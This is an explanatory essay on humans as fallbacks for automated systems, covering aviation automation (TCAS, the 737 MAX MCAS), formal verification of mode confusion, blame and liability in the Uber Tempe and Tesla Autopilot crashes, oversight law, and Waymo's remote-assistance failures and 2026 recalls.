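With Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system in fighter aircraft, the pilot flies and the automation supervises, which reverses the usual arrangement. Its developers gave it three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid the collision. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system brought the aircraft out of a steep dive while his instructor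 was still shouting at him over the radio to recover.

The same inequality explains why giving the machine this authority works well. An unconscious pilot fails every time, while the machine keeps harmful interventions rare by waiting until the last moment to act. The machine's one fixed manoeuvre is nearly always the right response. But it relies on a stored map of the terrain, so it would not react to a new mast missing from the map.

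The collision-avoidance system TCAS does not control the aircraft, but since a collision in 2002 its commands have taken priority over those of air traffic controllers. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told the 757's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. Within the same few seconds, a controller who could not see those commands told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed him, the 757's crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

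TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite instructions, so it depends on both crews following them. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level, which would probably also have kept them apart. The danger came from having two authorities and no clear rule about which took priority. Feary and Roth attribute the accident to ambiguous procedures for TCAS combined with unusual conditions in air traffic control.

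The conflict was also foreseeable. The year before, two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

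The exception leaves some judgement to the pilots, and they use it. Feary and Roth cite research, ten years after the collision, showing that crews may still follow a controller over TCAS in some contexts. Some of those decisions were appropriate, but nobody knows how often they are appropriate in real operations. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre. This removes a delay, and the crew can still disconnect the autopilot.

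### The 737 MAX

Boeing has traditionally let pilots override automation, but this did not prevent a serious failure in how the 737 MAX divided control between pilots and software. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviews how Boeing assessed MCAS. It relies on preliminary accident reports but also draws on Boeing's own safety analysis.

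When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle-of-attack reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. As first delivered, it needed a high reading from only one of the two sensors. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Two other switches could disconnect the stabiliser's motor.

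Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and left the pilots to recognise the problem and stop it. Its analysis used four assumptions, which were consistent with the regulator's rules and guidance:

- The crew will readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it will not need exceptional skill or strength.
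- The pilot will act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- The crew will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed. American rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a "catastrophic" rating should have ruled out relying on one sensor.

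Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off other warnings. On the real flights, the control column vibrated to warn of a stall from the moment the nose lifted for takeoff, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. The stabiliser moved later, amid these other signs of trouble, so the pilots faced a harder situation than the one Boeing had tested.

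| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the evening before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, then disconnected the motor, reconnected it and disconnected it again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not all of the last few | 189 died |
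| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently disconnected the motor with the nose still too low, then reconnected it | 157 died |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. After the first crash, the regulator issued an emergency instruction telling pilots to disconnect the motor and leave it disconnected. The Ethiopian crew disconnected it but still had to pull on the column to keep the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, they made two brief nose-up corrections that were possible only with the motor connected, and MCAS acted again five seconds later.

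Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they are strong evidence against an assumption that failure is very rare. If each crew had only a 1 percent chance of failing, the probability of at least two failures in three flights would be

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about one in 3,400. (The calculation treats the crews as independent, and it would overstate the case if other crews had met the fault and coped without anyone recording it.)

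The NTSB says that a design should limit the consequences of human error, and that a manufacturer may assume pilots will respond correctly only after it has examined everything they would see and hear. Some people hold the pilots largely responsible, since the procedure existed and one crew had managed with it. The crews' actions did matter, but NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between the assumptions used in certification and what the crews experienced, with several alarms sounding at once.

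MCAS also weakened the override that experienced 737 pilots would have expected. On earlier models, pulling back on the column stopped the motor from pushing the nose further down. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was acting, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back into a stall. The pilots still had formal authority over the stabiliser, but Boeing had removed one of the most natural ways to use it and left MCAS out of the manual. The ten-level scale would not have revealed this, because it ranks how much the computer does and not how well the person understands it.

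The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Where Boeing and other manufacturers had assumed that pilots would respond immediately to a failure, it wanted them to consider every alert that could accompany that failure. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when many alerts appear. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column. The software now detects false sensor readings, which it can do faster than any crew.

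### Using proof to find mode confusion

No part of MCAS's software had to malfunction for the accidents to happen. This is common. Feary and Roth cite a Boeing count of 75 fatal commercial jet accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which happened without a major component failure and with the aircraft's systems working as designed. Many such accidents involve mode confusion, in which a person loses track of the automation's state and therefore of what it will do next.

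One example is a Turkish Airlines 737 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009, killing nine people. A faulty altimeter reading caused the automatic throttle to reduce engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The pilots' display showed a label that could mean either of two throttle behaviours. The pilots expected one at that point, but the throttle was doing the other, and the aircraft stalled.

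*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews ways of finding such problems before an accident. Many of these methods use model checking, in which a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach. If it finds a state that violates a stated property, it prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there.

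Their simplest example is a light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose someone at the first switch has concluded that "up" means on. An analyst can model this belief next to the real circuit and ask whether the two ever disagree. The model checker would give this counterexample:

1. Both switches are down, and the light is off. The person expects it to be off.
2. The person flips the first switch up. The light comes on, as expected.
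3. Someone else flips the second switch up. The light goes off, but the first switch is still up, so the person believes it is on.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby applied the same idea to an airliner's autopilot. In an earlier simulator study, a crew had set an MD-88's autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft began to level off, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the instruction to stop at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft climbed past that altitude. Rushby modelled both the autopilot and how a pilot might plausibly understand it, and the model checker found this sequence. Designers could have found it the same way before the autopilot flew, if they had built such models.

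Analysts can also check an interface without modelling anyone's beliefs. For the controls of a medical syringe pump with 54 states, José Campos and Michael Harrison checked whether a user could get from each state to every other, a total of 2,862 routes. Other checks test whether each action has a visible effect, or whether two different behaviours ever share a label. A check for shared labels would have found the ambiguous display for the 737's throttle.

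These checks have the usual limits of formal verification. At the time of the review, methods for systems with continuously changing quantities could handle only about six such quantities, and Bolton and colleagues warn that the results depend on a valid model.

Models of people are especially hard to validate. Some analysts write the person's task as a formal procedure, such as the steps for entering a prescription, and check that the system stays safe if the person follows it. They can also include likely mistakes, such as skipping a step. But if an analyst had assumed, as Boeing did, that 737 MAX pilots would recognise unwanted movement at once and disconnect the motor, the check could have found the design safe.

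The cautious alternative is to let the modelled person do anything the controls allow, but few useful systems could pass verification that way, since the modelled pilot might fly a working aircraft into the ground. So the analyst has to rule out some human behaviour, and needs evidence that real people do not behave that way.

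## Who is held responsible when a person is the fallback?

Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to respond in a way that none of the three crews did. When a design depends on a person and that person fails, deciding who is responsible involves three easily confused things. A duty to intervene usually comes from a law, a contract or a manual. The practical ability to intervene depends on having the necessary information, time, practice and controls. Liability is what a person or company faces afterwards, such as a prosecution or a bill for damages.

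A person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose the manual for the walk-in oven tells the site supervisor to make sure nobody is inside, but the supervisor works in an office with no view of the oven. He has a duty but almost no ability to carry it out, and a court might still hold him liable. The colleague who noticed the toolbox was able to help but had no duty to, and nobody would have prosecuted her for walking past.

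### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She defines a moral crumple zone as the misattribution of responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. She writes mainly about public blame rather than legal liability.

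One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, newspapers were blaming human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. The case fits the definition well because the instruments had misled the operators about the water level, which was the main thing they needed to know.

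Air France 447 fits Elish's argument less well, because the pilots had full use of the controls but lacked preparation and clear information. Elish is right, though, that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Once the autopilot has disconnected properly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

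Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians repeated the dose. The press blamed the computer. She notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had worked on it for months before the story became public. Perhaps people with no control are fairly safe from blame, and those with a little control are more exposed, because someone can always name an action they could have taken. A few chosen cases can't show how often this happens.

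### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing a self-driving system in Volvo SUVs in Tempe, Arizona. One night, one of the SUVs struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

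| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
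| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

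Many people at Uber knew that pedestrians do this. The company trained its operators to expect it, and operators told investigators that it was routine. By then Uber's cars had driven the loop about 50,000 times. The condition was unanticipated only in that the software's model omitted it.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not alert her when this delay began. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although police tests showed that the car could manage about 9. If braking within the limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make it less severe.

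From the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. The distances needed to stop at 9 and at 7 metres per second squared are

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 21 \text{ metres} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}.$$

Full braking could therefore have stopped the car just in time if it had taken effect instantly, which no real brakes do. Under Uber's limit, the car could not have stopped in time even with instant braking. Slowing it would still have reduced the force of the impact or given Herzberg time to walk clear.

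The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off. Volvo had given Uber a way to disable it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, so these results deserve some caution, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down a good deal.

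That left Vasquez, whose personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

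Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. According to Fox News, her lawyers later said that while the show was playing, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's staff used.

Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. That would be enough for many drivers, but it leaves little margin, since takeovers in experiments took 2.7 seconds on average.

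Uber had made it harder for Vasquez to stay attentive. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. A new tablet simplified the logging, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors could review video from a camera facing the driver, but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, by which time she had completed the loop 73 times. Uber's test group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

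The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. The agency does not assign legal fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

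Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

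Elish, who wrote before the final accident report, thought the crash might produce a moral crumple zone. The early reaction supports this, since Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. But Vasquez could have seen Herzberg and braked, and she was breaking Uber's rule against using a phone, so some blame was reasonable. The stronger complaint is that she received more than her share. She was the only person convicted, although Uber had chosen the braking limits, removed her colleague and left the videos unwatched.

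### A jury divides the blame

Civil courts can split responsibility for a loss among several parties. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

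McGee had the duty to watch the road, and Fortune (2025) reports that he admitted he was wrong to be distracted. He settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla said he also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla partly liable. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped enable McGee's inattention. Parameter gives Tesla's share of the responsibility as 33 percent. This is consistent with the $42.6 million Tesla has to pay in compensation, which is about a third of the $129 million total loss the jury found.

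The jury held McGee twice as responsible for the crash as Tesla. The verdict still came to $243 million because $200 million of it was punitive damages.

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the verdict was contrary to Florida law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2026).

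The Florida verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable if its design made a driver's inattention more likely, even though the driver had a duty to pay attention. But the two cases do not show that the law has moved from blaming operators to blaming companies, because they decided different questions. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez for her own conduct, while the Miami jury had to divide a financial loss. Uber settled, so no court had to divide the loss from Herzberg's death.

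### Assigning the role in advance

Lawmakers and standards bodies try to settle some of this before anyone is hurt. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Autopilot, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch constantly and respond to hazards without being asked. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state by itself.

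J3016 assigns the fallback role but not liability, and even the role can be unclear in a test car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls Uber's car Level 3, while the NTSB says it was intended to be Level 4. Someone riding in a finished Level 4 car would have no duty to watch the road, but Vasquez had to watch it all the time because the system was unfinished.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Each authorised vehicle must have a company or other body that is responsible for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA explains.

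The user-in-charge still has to take over after a transition demand, which PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, describes as a timed demand from the vehicle. With a hypothetical limit of ten seconds, the user-in-charge would commit no offence if the car ran a red light after six seconds, but would no longer have immunity if it ran one after twelve. The Act requires the rules for authorising a vehicle to ensure that the period is long enough for someone to prepare and take control, and that the vehicle responds safely if nobody does.

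Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), also protects a person who takes the wheel when the car is already about to crash. The protection applies if the offence results from what the vehicle did earlier, unless the person's driving after taking over also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Because the duty is tied to a signal, nobody faces prosecution for failing to notice what the car missed. But a car that has not detected floodwater will not issue a demand, so the design gives up much of what an attentive person could contribute in an unanticipated condition. That seems a reasonable trade-off, given how poorly people watch reliable automation. The immunity covers only authorised features, so it would not protect a test driver like Vasquez. The immunity was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government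 later set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full system.

### Can a law require people to be able to intervene?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. (Cars and aircraft come under separate EU rules.) Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

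These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the revised dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, because they are bad at judging an algorithm's advice and at knowing when to override it. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to use and by moving responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose it to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight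 works, before adopting the algorithm.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it obliges providers to design for these abilities rather than presuming them. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, the provider has not complied. This is a fair reading of the text, but Article 14 sets no minimum standard for human performance, and for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own systems. A provider could add a stop button and a page about automation bias without testing whether anyone presses the button in time. Green's criticism would still apply to such a system.

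### Evidence of real control

A useful test would measure the person and the system together, in the conditions of the actual job. It would first record what the overseer could see and how much time they had left to act. In Tempe, the system's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help Vasquez. Her two to four seconds to act depended entirely on her own view of the road.

The company would also need to know how often overseers use such opportunities. It could test this by staging unannounced faults during ordinary shifts, after weeks in which nothing had gone wrong. It would need hundreds of these tests to show that overseers rarely fail, and the results would be weaker evidence of how they handle faults that nobody had thought to stage.

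For decisions such as screening job applicants, the number of overrides does not show how well an overseer is doing, because one who rarely overrides the system may have a very good system or may be approving everything. Finding out requires an independent check of the decisions. Suppose a review of 1,000 decisions finds that the system got 50 wrong, and that the overseer corrected 5 of these but reversed 20 correct decisions. This overseer had power over the outcomes but used it in a way that raised the number of errors from 50 to 65 (45 + 20).

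Authority also needs evidence. If managers penalise people who stop the system too often, a working stop button proves little.

Judging one person after an accident requires a comparison with others. In the "substitution test", popularised by the psychologist James Reason, investigators ask whether other people with the same training would have acted the same way in that position. If most of Vasquez's colleagues also spent a third of their time looking down, the job itself was the main problem, but if hardly any did, her own conduct would explain much more. Uber could have found out from the cameras in its cars, but it seldom reviewed the recordings.

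## What happens when remote staff are the fallback for a fleet of robotaxis?

Rafaela Vasquez had one car to supervise and could see the road. Robotaxi companies have since taken the person out of the car. When the software's confidence is low, the car sends a request to a small office staff who handle requests from the whole fleet. This arrangement, called remote assistance, avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described, because nobody has to watch a machine that rarely needs help, and the staff get regular practice at responding. It also creates new problems, and Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has run into several since late 2025.

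### A question from the car

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, a person advises the car's software, which decides whether to use the advice. When a car comes to an ambiguous situation, such as a partly blocked lane, its software sends a request to a pool of agents. A free agent answers the question or suggests a path, then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office published the replies in one document, which begins with Aurora's (2026). Waymo replied that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Waymo treats the ratio of agents to cars as confidential, but these figures imply about 43 cars per agent. Each agent has fewer cars on the road than that, since some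 are always parked or charging.

A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a remote centre in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds", and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies. It did not disclose how often the cars send requests.

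Because the agents do not watch the cars between requests, they can help only if the software detects that something is wrong. The outcome also depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. Aurora says its trucks will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds, whereas a Waymo car that has requested help at a dark traffic light waits for the answer.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

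That Saturday, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go out at about noon. Waymo's designers had anticipated dark lights, and the software treats each one as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours.

In some cases, though, the software sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. At about 5 pm, these requests rose well above their usual number and the answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at dark junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and instructed the cars to park or return to their depots.

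Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4 percent. (It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops.)

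Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the same day. So the software usually handled them, and most of the trouble came from the process for checking its decisions.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The staff responsible for helping stuck cars were also overloaded.

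Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, though the software's rule for when to request confirmation was part of the problem. Waymo says it set its confirmation rules early on, out of caution, and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for each request, but in a fleet the penalty rises with the number of other cars making requests, so a cautious rule that works for fifty cars can bring a thousand to a halt.

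Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so lost connections may have mattered little that night. An earthquake, however, could both increase the need for remote help and cut the connection to it.

### Eight staff or two hundred

Simple arithmetic shows how a well-staffed office can fall so far behind. The numbers here are illustrative, since Waymo does not publish its own. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends one request every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. The average number of busy agents is

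$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 8.$$

Requests sometimes bunch together by chance, so the company needs some spare staff. A standard queueing formula predicts that with 20 agents on duty, fewer than one request in 2,000 would have to wait. Sharing a few agents among many cars is therefore cheap and works very well on an ordinary day.

Now suppose a blackout makes every car ask 12 times an hour. The average becomes

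$$1{,}000 \times 12 \times \frac{1}{60} = 200.$$

The calculation for 20 agents assumed that the cars would need help independently of one another. In a blackout, they all have the same difficulty at once, and the spare capacity meant for requests that coincide by chance is far too small.

If the company had 70 agents, all free to help this city, they could answer 70 requests a minute. Each car would get an answer about once every 14.3 minutes. It would spend four of those minutes driving, 9.3 waiting and one with an agent. At any moment about 280 cars would be driving, 650 would be waiting and 70 would be getting help.

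Stationary cars can also trap each other. Pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the software and the agents deal with each car separately.

A company could hire enough agents for the worst hour, but most of them would have nothing to do for years, and they would lose practice as Bainbridge predicted. It could also reduce the number of requests the cars send. Waymo can now do this by marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. If the request rate in the example fell to three an hour, the average demand would be 50 agents and the queue would disappear. But agents would then check fewer of the cars' decisions when the junctions are most chaotic. Whether this matters depends on how often an agent's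 answer used to change what a car did, which Waymo has not disclosed.

Companies can also take cars off the road early. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, says in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer robotaxis if necessary. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December, Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began.

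### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car approached from the other direction, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

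The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

This agent had authority over the car, since it moved off after the answer, but did not understand the scene. The NTSB has not yet determined why. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage haste, but there is no evidence that it did here.

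Someone who had driven up to the bus would have seen it slow down, turn on its lights and open its doors. The agent joined partway through, to answer a yes-or-no question. Remote agents normally spend only seconds on each car, so they can't prepare the way Bainbridge's plant operators did.

Markey's inquiry covered transmission delays and the distance between staff and cars. Neither is a likely explanation here, because the agent was in the United States and the car was standing still. The delays in San Francisco also came mainly from waiting in the queue, which can take minutes, rather than from the quarter of a second a message takes to arrive from the Philippines.

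The companies all told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The software can sensibly reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question about something it could not determine itself. The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was until the bus left, without asking for help.

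People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus that morning, so the case does not show that robotaxis are worse than people around school buses. It does show that adding a person to a decision can make the decision worse.

### The 2026 recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report a recall to NHTSA, even if it can fix the defect with a remote software update. The reports give dates and the company's own description of each fault, so they show what happened after each repair.

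Waymo had already issued a recall over the school-bus problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software that Waymo used from August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November. The incident in Austin happened more than two months later. On 25 March 2026 another Waymo car illegally passed a bus in the city, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations came after Waymo had announced the repair, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

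NHTSA's recall report for the flooding problem of 20 April lists Waymo's operating restrictions as an interim remedy while a final one is developed. Even so, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Freeway roadworks have been the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other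 hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed on 25 June. The remedy also lets remote staff do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating on California freeways without a person at the wheel, calling its operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

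Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The second concerns police officers and other people who direct traffic by hand.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), from the car-gossip site AutoSpies, summarises the filings and describes the crash behind the second filing. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. A human driver would normally remember the officer. Uber's software in Tempe similarly did not retain Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

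| Condition | Repair | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
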